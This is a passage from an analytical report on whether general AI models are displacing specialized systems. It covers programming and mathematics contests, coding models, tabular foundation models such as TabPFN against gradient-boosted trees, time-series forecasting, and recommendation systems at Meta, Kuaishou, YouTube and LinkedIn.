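| IMO 2026 | Celia and dots-note-3.0 | 42 of 42 | The companies, which say the organizers graded them |
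| IOI 2026 | Nvidia's system | 535.4 of 600 | Nvidia, without IOI supervision |

The claim that the 2025 models had no special training also relies on the companies' own statements. The Decoder (2025) reports that OpenAI entered the IOI with a group of general-purpose models, including the one it used for that year's IMO, and a lightweight program for selecting answers. OpenAI's result rose from the 49th percentile to the 98th in a year.

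OpenAI made the same claim about the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), in which university teams have five hours for 12 problems: "we did not train any model specifically for the ICPC" (quoted in Willison, 2025). GPT-5 solved 11 problems, and an experimental model solved the hardest on its ninth submission. The best human team also solved 11. In Google DeepMind (2025), the contest's executive director, Bill Poucher, called Gemini's results gold-level. OpenAI used a separate test environment, which commenters on jonathanirvings's Codeforces blog suspected was less restrictive than the students'.

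The AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan provide stronger evidence, because the organizers themselves ran the 2026 match between OpenAI's system and 12 of the world's best programmers. The system solved all five problems in the algorithm division and scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the runner-up. Its developers described it as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small program that lets it use more computation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI also won the other division, where the organizers had chosen a problem designed to favor people.

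Some newspapers reported perfect scores at the 2026 IMO for four more systems, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) explains that these scores came from a private test by Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, and that AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude did the grading. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic. Even the claim that the two Chinese systems were officially graded comes from the companies, and HotNews' *Premieră* (2026), relaying the news agency AFP, attributes the claim to Xiaohongshu.

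### Why better solvers still need checkers

Lean's core is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. People wrote those rules, so the checker is a hand-built system, as are the compilers and test programs used to judge code. The models that write proofs and programs have improved hugely without replacing these checkers, because confirming a given answer is a different job from finding one among countless possibilities. Apart from bugs, Lean already checks proofs without error and with little computation, so a language model could hardly do it better.

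A stronger solver can also make a checker more useful, because people then attempt longer proofs. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and a model gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others. The whole proof then has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of being correct. At 99.9% accuracy per step, the chance is still only about 90%. If a checker rejects each faulty step and the model tries that step again, even the 99% model needs only about 101 step attempts on average to finish a correct proof.

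Programs that check answers also help train the models that solve the problems. In Nvidia's reinforcement learning, the software compiled and ran each program and gave a reward of 1 for full credit and 0 for anything less. The model made 16 attempts at each problem and learned from a problem only when some attempts succeeded and others failed, because it learned by comparing them. AlphaProof learned in much the same way from Lean's checks of its proofs. AlphaZero's programmers likewise gave it the rules of Go and let it learn the strategy, so hand-written rules for judging an answer are compatible with Sutton's lesson.

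An automated checker can't determine whether a formal statement or a set of tests captures what people intended. Lean may accept a proof of a statement that differs from what the mathematician meant, and a program may pass every test and still fail on an untested input. General models have begun to take over the work of deciding what to check. For example, o3 wrote its own tests, but it still needed a computer to run them.

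### Coding models at work

Contest problems are short and precisely stated, while working programmers usually change large existing programs to meet vague requirements. A general model that wins contests will therefore not necessarily replace a specialized coding model at work.

OpenAI has alternated between specialized and general models for coding. In 2021 it introduced Codex, a language model trained further on code, which powered the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. It shut that model down in 2023 in favor of general ones, then reused the name in May 2025 for a coding model based on o3. In September 2025 it was selling GPT-5-Codex at the same price as GPT-5 (OpenAI, *Introducing upgrades to Codex*, 2025).

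OpenAI's last separate coding model was GPT-5.3-Codex, from February 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its dedicated coding model Codex again, folding it into GPT-5.5*. In an April post that Willison (2026) quotes, Romain Huet, OpenAI's head of developer experience, confirmed that since GPT-5.4 "there's no separate coding line anymore". OpenAI still offers the Codex software, which lets a model edit files and run programs. It has presumably also kept much of the specialized training, but now applies it to the general model. OpenAI has reversed a decision to drop separate coding models once before and could do so again.

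Other laboratories differ on whether to build separate models for coding. Anthropic's Claude Code runs on the company's general models. In 2025, Alibaba released a separate coding model called Qwen3-Coder, and Mistral released one called Devstral.

Companies that sell programming tools have also trained their own models. In October 2025, Cursor introduced Composer and Cognition introduced SWE-1.5. Both companies emphasized speed, which matters to programmers waiting for each edit. But the evidence for the models' quality came mainly from the companies, and Cursor used its own private benchmark. Neither Composer nor SWE-1.5 appears on Vals AI's leaderboard, so it offers no independent comparison of them with general models.

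The leaderboard includes the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, which scored 53.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model from the same month, scored 51.8% at less than half the cost. The coding model's lead is small, though the two models come from different companies and the test uses contest problems. By October, the small general model GPT-6 Luna had scored 55.6% at $0.20 per problem, while GPT-5.3-Codex cost $2.68 per problem.

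The strongest argument for specialized coding models is that fine-tuning can make a small model much better. Ficek and colleagues raised the single-attempt score of a model that uses 3 billion parameters at a time from 21.7% to 48.5% on the 2025 IOI, beating the 45.5% scored by Nvidia's untuned general model, which uses 55 billion at a time. A company with many users could save a lot of money by running a small tuned model, as long as cheap general models don't improve faster than the company can retrain its own.

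### The verdict for programming and mathematics

General models now do much of the programming work for which OpenAI once kept a separate model. Nvidia's contest models are specialists derived from general models. No reliable public figures show how much code is written by general models and how much by specialists. Specialists developed independently of general models have little presence in this field, and AlphaCode and AlphaProof were research systems, so their defeat in contests did not change what most programmers or mathematicians use.

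Compilers, test programs and Lean are hand-built systems that are still in use, but they are only weak evidence against the forecast because general models use them rather than compete with them. Rezaee calls this arrangement orchestration.

Models with broad training overtook systems built for contests in both programming and mathematics, which strongly supports the training premise. The deployment premise has held at OpenAI, which found one model sufficient for coding and everything else, but it remains unproven for tools that need very fast or very cheap answers. The strong form of the forecast fails again because companies still make coding models, although general models have come closer to fulfilling it in programming than in translation or medicine.

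## Prediction from tables and time series

Many routine business decisions rely on predictions from tables. A bank uses a table with a row for each past loan and a column for each fact about the borrower to predict which new applicants will fail to repay. Payment companies use past transactions to catch fraud, and shops use past sales to decide how much to order. In 2019, the usual tool for this work was gradient-boosted decision trees, which learn from scratch on every new table. By late 2026, neural networks trained on millions of artificial tables led the main public benchmarks. These networks are general models of tables but not language models, which have done much worse on tables than on text.

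### How gradient-boosted trees work

A decision tree checks a few conditions on a row, such as whether the borrower's income is above $30,000, and gives a prediction at the end of each path. One small tree predicts badly, so gradient boosting adds up many of them, training each new tree on the errors left by the earlier ones. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the best-known programs for this. They are used well beyond banking. For example, *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction and Design Guidance for Asphalt Concrete* applies XGBoost to the strength of road surfaces.

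Suppose a sandwich shop wants to predict its daily sales from the day and the weather. The figures are invented.

| Day | Weather | Sales | First guess | Error | After tree 1 | Error | After tree 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday | Dry | 50 | 60 | −10 | 40 | +10 | 50 |
| Weekday | Rain | 30 | 60 | −30 | 40 | −10 | 30 |
| Weekend | Dry | 90 | 60 | +30 | 80 | +10 | 90 |
| Weekend | Rain | 70 | 60 | +10 | 80 | −10 | 70 |

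The first guess is the average, 60. The program then looks for the split that reduces the error most. If it splits the rows by day, the average error is −20 on weekdays and +20 at weekends, and correcting for this cuts the sum of squared errors from 2,000 to 400. Splitting by weather would only cut it to 1,600, so tree 1 splits by day. The remaining errors depend on the weather, so tree 2 adds 10 on dry days and subtracts 10 on wet ones.

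Real data don't fit this neatly, so the program applies only a fraction of each correction, builds hundreds of trees, and stops when its predictions on held-back rows no longer improve. For yes-or-no questions such as loan default, the trees adjust a score that a formula converts into a probability.

Boosting is a general method in Sutton's sense, because the same procedure works on any table. But each model is specialized to the table it was trained on, so one that predicts defaults on car loans is no use for mortgages.

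*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) cites two comparisons from 2022 in which boosted trees often predicted more accurately than neural networks, with less computation or less tuning. The better-known one, by Léo Grinsztajn and two colleagues, used medium-sized tables of about 10,000 rows. One reason they gave is that neural networks tend to learn smooth curves, while the patterns in real tables often contain sudden steps. For example, a lender may refuse everyone under 18, and a tree can capture that rule exactly with a single question. Grinsztajn was later the first-listed author of the technical report on a neural network that beats boosted trees.

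### How TabPFN learns from artificial tables

That network belongs to a series called TabPFN, which researchers at the University of Freiburg began and their company Prior Labs now develops. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, published the version that made it widely known, in *Nature*, in January 2025. It works in three steps:

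1. Software generates an artificial table. It draws a random diagram of causes and effects and passes random numbers through it, adding noise at each link. Some links are small neural networks and others are decision trees. The software picks some points in the diagram as columns and one as the answer to predict, then distorts or deletes some values to imitate messy real data.
2. A Transformer receives the table with some of the answers hidden and predicts them. Training adjusts its parameters to improve these predictions over about 100 million tables.
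3. A user supplies a real table, such as 2,000 past loans with known outcomes and 50 new applications. The network processes all 2,050 rows together and outputs a probability for each new application. Its parameters do not change.

In the third step, TabPFN learns from the examples in its input, much as a language model picks up a pattern from examples in a prompt. Boosting would train a new model on the 2,000 loans, while TabPFN has already learned how to make predictions from known rows and applies the same procedure to any table.

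The procedure approximates Bayesian statistics. Let *D* be the rows with known answers, *x* a new row, *y* its answer, and φ the unknown mechanism that produced the table. The ideal prediction is an average over all possible mechanisms, weighted by how well each one explains the known rows:

*p*(*y* | *x*, *D*) = ∫ *p*(*y* | *x*, φ) *p*(φ | *D*) dφ

Suppose the artificial tables came from only two equally common mechanisms. Under one, 80% of people who pay late go on to default, and under the other, 20% do. A new table contains three late payers, all of whom defaulted. The probability that it came from the first mechanism is 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³), or about 98.5%. The next late payer's chance of default is therefore 0.985 × 0.8 + 0.015 × 0.2, or about 79%. TabPFN never carries out this calculation explicitly, but a network that minimizes its errors over millions of such tables has to end up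 close to the same answer.

Hollmann and colleagues present TabPFN as the latest case of learned components replacing hand-made ones, and they name SIFT features as an earlier example of what was replaced. This fairly describes the learning procedure, but people still contribute knowledge through the model's design and training data. The *Nature* version is designed so that the order of rows and columns doesn't matter. People also decide what kinds of artificial tables to generate for training. When Prior Labs found that its models were weak on tables with many columns or many categories, it changed the generator to produce more tables like that.

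### Larger tables and newer versions

Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real datasets with at most 10,000 rows and 500 columns. They scaled the scores on each dataset so that the best result was 1 and the worst was 0. In classification, TabPFN averaged 0.939 with default settings, while CatBoost, the next best method, averaged 0.752. After up to four hours of tuning for each method, the averages were 0.952 and 0.822. CatBoost still won on some datasets. The scaling also makes small differences look large. If the results on a dataset ran from 0.90 to 0.92, a gap of 0.1 on the scaled measure would be only 0.002 in the original scores.

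In 2.8 seconds, TabPFN outperformed a combination of the strongest older methods that had been tuned for four hours. TabPFN ran on a graphics processor and the older methods did not, though they would not have benefited from one. The 2.8 seconds exclude TabPFN's original training, which took two weeks on eight processors but only has to be done once.

The size limit has since risen a hundredfold. The table shows the largest tables for which the developers recommend or have tested each version.

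| Version | Published | Rows | Columns | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v1 | 2023 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 |
| TabPFN v2 (*Nature*) | January 2025 | 10,000 | 500 | 7 to 11 |
| TabPFN-2.5 | November 2025 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 10 to 11 |
| TabPFN-3 | May 2026 | 1,000,000 | 200 | 53 to 58 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | September 2026 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 |

Even the newest version has only about a thousandth as many parameters as Cohere's North Small Translate, which has 218 billion. For tables with more than about 128,000 rows, this version's running time grows with the square of the number of rows, so a million rows take 25 times as long as 200,000.

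### The benchmark and its maintainers

The main public ranking of models for tabular data is TabArena, which its maintainers update as new models appear. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how they chose 51 datasets from 1,053 candidates and compared 16 models. When the ranking launched in June 2025, the best neural networks already performed at least about as well as boosted trees.

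By September 2026, the ranking covered 89 methods. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the company's new model came first. It beat the best method without this kind of pretraining, a neural network called RealMLP, in 96% of comparisons. That figure is for a proprietary mode that uses extra computation on each prediction. Other companies, including Google with TabFM, have built competing table models. Every method in the top ten was either a table model or an automated system that tunes and combines many models.

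AutoGluon's *Version 1.6.0*, the release notes for one such automated system, reports earlier results on a smaller version of the test. TabPFN-3 had an Elo rating of 1632 and a tuned RealMLP had 1480, which gives TabPFN-3 an expected win rate of about 71% against RealMLP. Training took 26 seconds for TabPFN-3 and almost nine hours for RealMLP. AutoGluon scored higher than both, at 1821, by combining several table models.

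TabArena is public, but it is not independent of the developers whose models it compares. Two of its four maintainers work for Prior Labs, and a third helped create both RealMLP and a rival table model, TabICLv2. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) discloses these ties, yet it reports results that were awkward for Prior Labs. It argues that standard benchmarks favor table models by holding back test rows at random. Random test rows match the work of an investigator who reviews last year's card payments for fraud, but a system that blocks fraud as it happens must use this month's payments to predict next month's, and criminals change their methods.

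Purucker and colleagues assembled 142 datasets, some of which require predictions about later dates or about groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital. Table models clearly beat the best conventional method on half of the datasets, matched it on another fifth, and clearly lost to it on 42. After the team accounted for other differences, having more than 100,000 training rows and having unfamiliar groups explained the losses.

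Prior Labs says that TabPFN-3.5 now ranks first on this harder benchmark too. But tuned neural networks trained on each dataset still lead on large tables, unfamiliar groups and predictions about later dates. TabPFN-3.5 matches them on tables of up to 100,000 rows. In some of these tests, Prior Labs also let its model use group labels that the benchmark normally removes.

### Tests by outside researchers

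Baesens and colleagues, who work mainly at universities, provide the best outside evidence on credit. They compared 33 methods on 14 loan-default datasets, measuring accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Test | TabPFN-3 | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets cut to 750 loans | 0.700 | 0.677 |
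| Datasets cut to 30,000 loans | 0.763 | 0.754 |
| 15% of borrowers default | 0.783 | 0.770 |
| 0.25% of borrowers default | 0.718 | 0.683 |

TabPFN-3 led throughout, but its lead was small where data were plentiful and larger where loans or defaults were few, as Ngo's version of the forecast predicts. The lead was also larger on the harder task of predicting how much money the lender loses after a default, where TabPFN-3 explained 53.7% of the variation and CatBoost 48.7%.

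TabPFN-3 also underestimated the default rate on all 14 datasets, by 1.42 percentage points on average. For a bank with 10,000 loans, that would mean 142 unexpected defaults. The error matters little to a lender who only needs to rank applicants, but it matters to one deciding how much capital to hold. CatBoost overestimated the default rate by a similar amount, which is a safer error for a bank. Logistic regression, a much older method that adds up weighted columns, had almost no average error. A bank can correct such errors with a separate calibration step.

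Tests on medical data are less favorable to TabPFN. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) compared TabPFN-2.5 with 12 conventional methods on 12 tasks, such as predicting whether a cancer patient would survive five years. TabPFN beat the best conventional method on two tasks and lost on ten, though most differences were within 0.02 AUC. Its median running time was 5.5 times that of the best conventional method. Choosing the best of 12 methods after seeing the results favors the conventional side, and some datasets had more patients than TabPFN-2.5 can handle well.

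Shaktah and colleagues also list 21 earlier clinical comparisons. By their count, seven favored TabPFN, seven favored conventional methods, and in seven the result depended on the task. Many of these studies use private datasets, and their methods vary, so the even split may hide differences between kinds of data. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), a newer version, TabPFN-3, scored higher than XGBoost on small datasets about diabetes (0.842 to 0.828) and heart disease (0.901 to 0.885), but lower on two collections of intensive-care records (0.792 to 0.819 and 0.759 to 0.792).

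### Language models on tables

A language model can also predict from a table if the rows are turned into text. TabLLM, introduced in 2022, wrote them as sentences such as "The age is 42" and asked a language model for the answer. Rezaee finds that this approach has its clearest advantage when there are only a handful of labeled examples. With more examples, boosted trees predict better and use much less compute.

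The advantage comes from the column names. A language model's training text includes the fact that missed payments are a bad sign, so the model can make a sensible guess about a borrower without any example loans. TabPFN receives only the values. *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, a study of clinical predictions, notes that this context becomes crucial when there are only tens or hundreds of patients. With thousands, a model can learn most of what it needs from patterns in the values.

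Language models may have achieved some of their stronger results by memorizing the test data, since popular test datasets are on the internet, often with the answers. In 2024, Sebastian Bordt and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the opening rows of well-known datasets and found that the models could continue several of the files word for word. The models also predicted better on datasets they had seen in training than on ones released later. If a model remembers the answers to 40% of the test rows and gets 70% of the others right, it will score 82% on the test but 70% on a bank's private data.

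Rezaee describes a similar problem with Tabula-8B, a language model fine-tuned on tables, whose developers reported a lead of 5 to 15 points over XGBoost and TabPFN. Later researchers fine-tuned the same base model to follow instructions, without showing it any tables, and it reached 92.2% of Tabula-8B's average accuracy. They also found test data in Tabula-8B's training set. These studies concern language models from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may well do better. But a language model in 2026 can handle a large table more easily by writing a program that trains XGBoost on it, and the scoring rules count that work for XGBoost.

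### Forecasting from past values

A time series is a sequence of measurements, such as a shop's sales on each day. Boosted trees have also forecast time series well. In a 2020 contest to forecast Walmart's sales, the winning entry combined several boosted-tree models built with LightGBM. Developers then tried to adapt language models, reasoning that a network able to predict the next word might also predict the next number.

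In 2024, Mingtian Tan and colleagues tested whether language models help predict time series in three well-known systems (Time-LLM, GPT4TS and CALF). Each system passed a time series through an existing language model and added some trainable parts. Tan and colleagues removed the language model or replaced it with a much simpler component, then retrained the rest. According to Rezaee, the reduced systems did better in most comparisons across 13 datasets, and training and prediction took as little as a thousandth of the time.

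Two further experiments support the result. The systems did just as well when the language model started from random parameters, so its training on text had contributed nothing. Shuffling the input values also barely changed the forecasts, although their order should matter a great deal. The three systems used small, old language models (GPT-2 and a 7-billion-parameter Llama), so the experiments don't rule out that a larger model could help.

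Training on time series themselves has worked better. Amazon's Chronos, from 2024, applies the design of a language model to time series instead of text. It sorts the values of each series into numbered bins and learns to predict the next bin. After training on many series, it can forecast a new one without further training. TiRex, a 2025 model with a different network design, set a record on GIFT-Eval, a public collection of forecasting tests. AutoGluon's 2026 release added another pretrained forecaster, Toto-2. AutoGluon's developers report that the new forecasting presets beat the previous version's in 65% of comparisons.

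TabPFN can also forecast. To forecast sales, the user gives each date a row, with columns for features such as the day of the week and the month, and leaves future sales blank. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that a version specialized for time series came second on another public test, fev-bench. Four months later, the company said that the ordinary TabPFN-3.5 had beaten that version without special training on time series. The newer model was also larger and better at everything else, so this does not prove that specialization is useless, and a specialized TabPFN-3.5 might do better still. But as with BloombergGPT, the next general model made up for the lack of specialized training.

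### What banks and payment companies use

Lenders still use the older methods for credit scoring. Baesens and colleagues describe boosting as the standard way to build highly accurate scorecards, and logistic regression as an important reference model for regulators and lenders. They warn that a bank using an outside company's table model would have to validate the model on the bank's own loans, and possibly revalidate it after each update.

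Table models also need more memory than boosted trees. TabPFN-3 stores intermediate results so that it doesn't have to process the known rows again for each prediction, and these results take up about 7 gigabytes for a million rows. By default it combines eight runs, so the total could reach 56 gigabytes. A typical boosted-tree model takes up a few megabytes and runs on an ordinary processor.

There is clear commercial interest in table models but little documented use. According to the University of Freiburg's *From a Nature paper to a billion-dollar investment by SAP*, the business software company SAP will acquire Prior Labs and invest more than a billion euros in it over four years. SAP plans to build TabPFN into its products, where many large firms keep their tables. People have downloaded TabPFN more than three million times, but many downloads must be for research, because the license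 for the newest models forbids production use without a commercial agreement. AutoGluon's recommended preset leaves TabPFN out for this reason. It combines LightGBM with table models that are free for commercial use, so boosted trees still contribute to its predictions.

Payment companies have built their own large models. In May 2025, Stripe announced one trained on tens of billions of transactions. The model converts each payment into a list of numbers, and a smaller model uses sequences of these lists to detect attacks. One such attack is card testing, in which criminals make small purchases to find out which stolen card numbers still work. Stripe said this approach had raised its detection rate for card-testing attacks on large businesses from 59% to 97%.

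The figure is Stripe's own, and outsiders can't check it without the company's data. A detection rate is also hard to judge without knowing how many legitimate payments the system blocks. Baesens and colleagues attribute the reported gains of PRAGMA, a comparable banking model, to private records of transactions and other events. They expect such models to make a firm's own data more valuable. Tens of billions of payments is at least ten thousand times what TabPFN-3.5 can take in, so private logs do seem to protect specialists here.

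### The verdict for tables and time series

Public evidence suggests that separate specialized models still dominate production. A bank's boosted trees, for example, are trained on that bank's loans and don't derive from a general model. Stripe's fraud detector does derive from a broader model, but that model covers only payments, so the detector also counts as specialized. The strong form of the forecast therefore fails more clearly here than in translation, medicine or programming.

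Training one general network on many tables has worked better than its use in production suggests. One network trained on many artificial tables now predicts more accurately than models trained on a single table, at least on most public tests with up to 100,000 rows. If a bank used such a network, for example TabPFN, unchanged to score loans, that task would count as absorbed by a general model, though one that handles only tables. Language models, which most people have in mind when they make the forecast, have absorbed little of this work and mostly help by writing code for the older tools.

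The trend favors table models. In 2022 they could handle a thousand rows, and boosted trees led on medium-sized tables. By 2026 the trees had lost the top places on TabArena. Large tables, fraud that changes from month to month, and the cost of replacing a validated system still favor specialized systems. SAP's plan will test the deployment premise, since its customers could use a table model without building one.

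## Recommendation and advertising

Video sites, social networks and online shops have far more items than anyone could browse, so they use recommendation systems to decide what each person sees next, including which ads. In 2019, most of these systems relied on thousands of measurements that engineers had designed. By 2026, Meta, YouTube and the Chinese video company Kuaishou had moved much of that work to large neural networks trained on records of what their users do. Sutton's general methods have clearly prevailed here, but mostly in the form of specialized models. A general language model still costs too much to run to score every item for every visitor.

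### How a platform fills a feed

A recommendation system has a fraction of a second to pick a few items from a catalogue of millions or billions. According to *360Brew* (Sanjabi and Firooz, 2025), companies usually split the work into retrieval and ranking. The retrieval stage quickly narrows the catalogue to hundreds or thousands of candidates. The ranking stage then uses a slower, more accurate model to predict what the person would do with each candidate, such as click on it or watch it to the end.

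Retrieval usually depends on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent users and items. Suppose a user's embedding is (0.9, 0.1), a cooking video's is (0.8, 0.2) and a football clip's is (0.1, 0.9). The system multiplies the user's numbers by the corresponding numbers for each item and adds the results. The cooking video scores 0.74 and the football clip scores 0.18, so the system retrieves the cooking video. Nobody decides what the numbers mean, because training starts with random values and adjusts them until items that people clicked on score higher than items they ignored.

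Real embeddings are much longer, and a platform may need one for every item. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai, Liao and colleagues, 2024) calculates that ten billion embeddings of 512 numbers each would take up 60 terabytes during training. Embedding tables can be far larger than the rest of the model. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) reports that the neural network accounts for only 0.4% of the parameters in YouTube's main retrieval model.

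Ranking models also use hand-made features, such as how often a person clicked on cooking videos last week. A large platform may have tens of thousands of them. In advertising, the model must get the probabilities right as well as their order. If one advertiser offers $2 per click for an ad with a 1% chance of a click, showing it earns the platform an average of 2 cents. If another offers $1 per click for an ad with a 3% chance, showing it earns an average of 3 cents.

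The most valuable data are the platform's own logs of who clicked on, watched or bought what. A general language model's training data include a lot of text about cooking, but not the fact that people who liked one clip last night also liked another. The logs also go out of date quickly, because users keep uploading new items and their interests change.

Zhai and colleagues at Meta measured how much the logs matter by checking how often a model's top 100 suggestions included the item a person went on to choose. The rate was 11.6% for a model given only the items' content, 29.0% for Meta's conventional system, and 36.9% for a new model trained on the full record of user actions. A prompt can hold one person's recent actions but not the records of everyone else's choices.

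### Meta replaces features with sequences

The new model takes a user's history as input, in the form of a sequence of items and actions, such as a video, a like, another video and a skip. For retrieval, it predicts the next item the user will respond well to. For ranking, the system adds a candidate to the end of the sequence and the model predicts the user's action on it. Zhai and colleagues call this a generative recommender, because it continues a history much as a language model continues a text. Engineers no longer need a separate feature for last week's clicks on cooking videos, since those clicks are already in the sequence.

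Their results closely resemble the crossing lines in Sutton's argument. With little computation, the conventional system could still win, thanks to its hand-made features. But it stopped improving at about 200 billion parameters, while the generative recommender kept improving up to 1.5 trillion. If *C* is the computation used for training, in the units of their chart, the line they fitted to the retrieval results is

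hit rate = 0.15 + 0.0195 × ln *C*

Each tenfold increase in computation adds 0.0195 × ln 10, or about 4.5 percentage points. The team considers even half a point significant.

Meta also tested the model on live users against a conventional system that hundreds of people had improved over several years. When the new model did the ranking, the main measure of engagement rose by 12.4% and the main measure of consumption by 4.4%. In retrieval, adding the new model to the existing sources raised engagement by 6.2%, while replacing the main existing source with it raised engagement by 5.1%. These are Meta's own measurements, and Zhai and colleagues don't say exactly which actions they count.

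The ranking model needs 285 times as much computation as the old one, yet Meta's servers handled 1.5 to 3 times as many requests with it. Much of the saving comes from processing many candidates together, which avoids reprocessing the person's history for each one. Meta has deployed such models on several of its services.

### One advertising model teaches hundreds

Meta has since applied the approach to advertising on a larger scale. Meta (2025) says its Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM) learns from ads and ordinary posts across the company's apps, so people's responses to video ads on Instagram can improve predictions for Facebook. Meta credits GEM with increasing ad conversions (actions the advertiser wants, such as purchases) by 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook's main feed in the second quarter of 2025.

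GEM improves the ads people see mainly by teaching hundreds of smaller models, each serving a particular part of Meta's business. Some learn directly from GEM by distillation. Others learn from intermediate models GEM has taught, or reuse some of GEM's parameters. A teacher model's predictions may be out of date by the time a smaller model learns from them, so Meta adds a component that corrects them using the latest clicks and purchases. Meta also keeps training GEM itself on new data.

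Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026) reports that GEM has trillions of parameters in its embedding tables and billions in the rest of the network. Over 12 months, Meta quadrupled the computation used to train GEM. Meta also had to rewrite much of the software that works for language models, partly because user histories vary so much in length that padding them to the same size could waste half the computation.

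Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) explains how the company gets around the time limit on each request. A large model processes thousands of a user's past actions in advance and stores a summary. When the user opens the app, a smaller model combines the summary with their latest actions and the available ads. Accuracy rises with the logarithm of computation, and Meta sees no sign of it levelling off. The company reports cumulative gains of 6% in conversions on Instagram, and 3% in conversions and 3.5% in ad clicks on Facebook. Other improvements to its models contributed to these gains, so the figures don't measure the effect of this design alone.

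General models play a supporting role. Meta uses them to describe what ads contain. As Ngo's version of the forecast predicts, this helps most with new ads and advertisers, which have few clicks to learn from.

### Kuaishou merges the two stages

Kuaishou went further and combined retrieval and ranking in one model, OneRec. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported in *OneRec* that an early version of the model increased watch time in the company's main feed by 1.6%.

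OneRec recommends videos by generating a three-part code for each one. The first part places the video in a broad group, and the other two narrow it down. Each part has 8,192 possible values, which allows about 550 billion combinations, enough for a catalogue of billions. Similar videos share the start of their codes, so the model can apply what it has learned about old videos to new ones.

*OneRec Technical Report* (2025) explains that MiniCPM-V, a general model, helps create the codes by processing each video's caption, speech and images. The recommender itself learns from Kuaishou's logs. The team trained versions with 15 million to 2.6 billion parameters, and the larger ones made better predictions.

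By June 2025, OneRec was handling about a quarter of the requests to Kuaishou's two main apps. The company reported that time spent rose by 0.54% in the main app and 1.24% in the lighter version. It also reported that OneRec, a single large model, cost 10.6% as much to operate as the old system, a chain of small models. OneRec was cheaper because the old system had used more than half of its serving resources to store data and move it between its many parts.

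People still had to choose OneRec's objective. When the team rewarded it only for the predicted chance that someone would watch a video, time in the app rose but the number of videos viewed fell, by more than 10% in most tests. OneRec also recommended more clips from content farms, accounts that mass-produce reposted videos. The team reduced the reward for such clips above a set share, which cut their exposure by 9.59% without reducing watch time. People supplied these rewards to OneRec, just as they supplied the rules of Go to AlphaZero.

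Similar systems have spread in 2026. *OneMall* (2026) describes a family of generative recommenders for Kuaishou's online shopping, and *Generative End-to-end Ad Retrieval at Douyin* (2026) applies the approach to ads on the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. Researchers have also begun to look for weaknesses, such as the neglect of the many items that few people choose (*Generative Recommenders Forget the Long Tail*, 2026). An embedding table has a separate entry for each rare item, whereas codes make items share what the model learns.

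### What Gemini contributed at YouTube

PLUM, a project by Google DeepMind and YouTube, tested whether a recommender benefits from starting with a general language model. The team started with a small model from Google's Gemini 1.5 family that has about 4.2 billion parameters and uses 900 million at a time. They first taught it codes for YouTube's videos, then trained it further on about 260 billion tokens. Half of the training examples in this second step came from viewing histories, and half from titles, descriptions and other information about videos. Finally, they fine-tuned the model to predict which video a person would click on next.

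He and colleagues trained four versions to separate the effect of starting from Gemini from that of further training on YouTube data. Two versions started from Gemini and two from random parameters, and one of each pair skipped the YouTube training. All four received the final fine-tuning on clicks. The scores measure how often a version's top ten suggestions included the right video on the following day.

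| Starting point | Without further training on YouTube data | With further training on YouTube data |
|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Gemini | 0.23 | 0.28 |

Starting from Gemini rather than from random parameters added 0.04 when the model had only the final fine-tuning, but just 0.01 when it also had the further training. The further training added 0.08 to the model that started from random parameters. The experiment therefore supports the training premise only weakly, because the model could also learn most of what Gemini contributed from YouTube's own data, and the 0.01 difference might shrink or grow if the team repeated the experiment.

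PLUM supplies candidates in production for both long videos and Shorts, YouTube's short-video format. In live tests, the team added PLUM's suggestions to the existing candidates and, for comparison, gave the best existing retrieval model the same number of extra places. PLUM increased views by 0.80% for long videos and 0.39% for Shorts. In a separate comparison of the two models' suggestions, PLUM drew on a wider range of videos. The number of different videos that made up 95% of those shown was 2.6 times as high for long videos and 13 times as high for Shorts.

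Training PLUM took little more than half the computation of training the older model, because PLUM learned from about 250 million examples a day instead of several billion. But YouTube and Google tested PLUM as an addition to the old system, not as a replacement for it. The PLUM paper leaves ranking for future work.

### LinkedIn's attempt to replace thirty models

LinkedIn tried a more ambitious use of a general model. Its 360Brew has 150 billion parameters and is built on Mixtral 8x22B, an open language model from Mistral. All of its input is text. For example, a prompt might include a description of a software engineer, a list of the jobs she has applied for or ignored, and a question about whether she will apply for another. The system uses the probability of the model's answer as a score.

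Companies usually build a separate model for each such prediction. Sanjabi and Firooz report that 360Brew handled more than 30 tasks, from job recommendations to posts in the feed, and matched or beat LinkedIn's production models on past data. A small team built it in nine months, while teams at least as large had spent years on the dedicated models. 360Brew also roughly matched or beat the production models on four tasks that were not in its training data.

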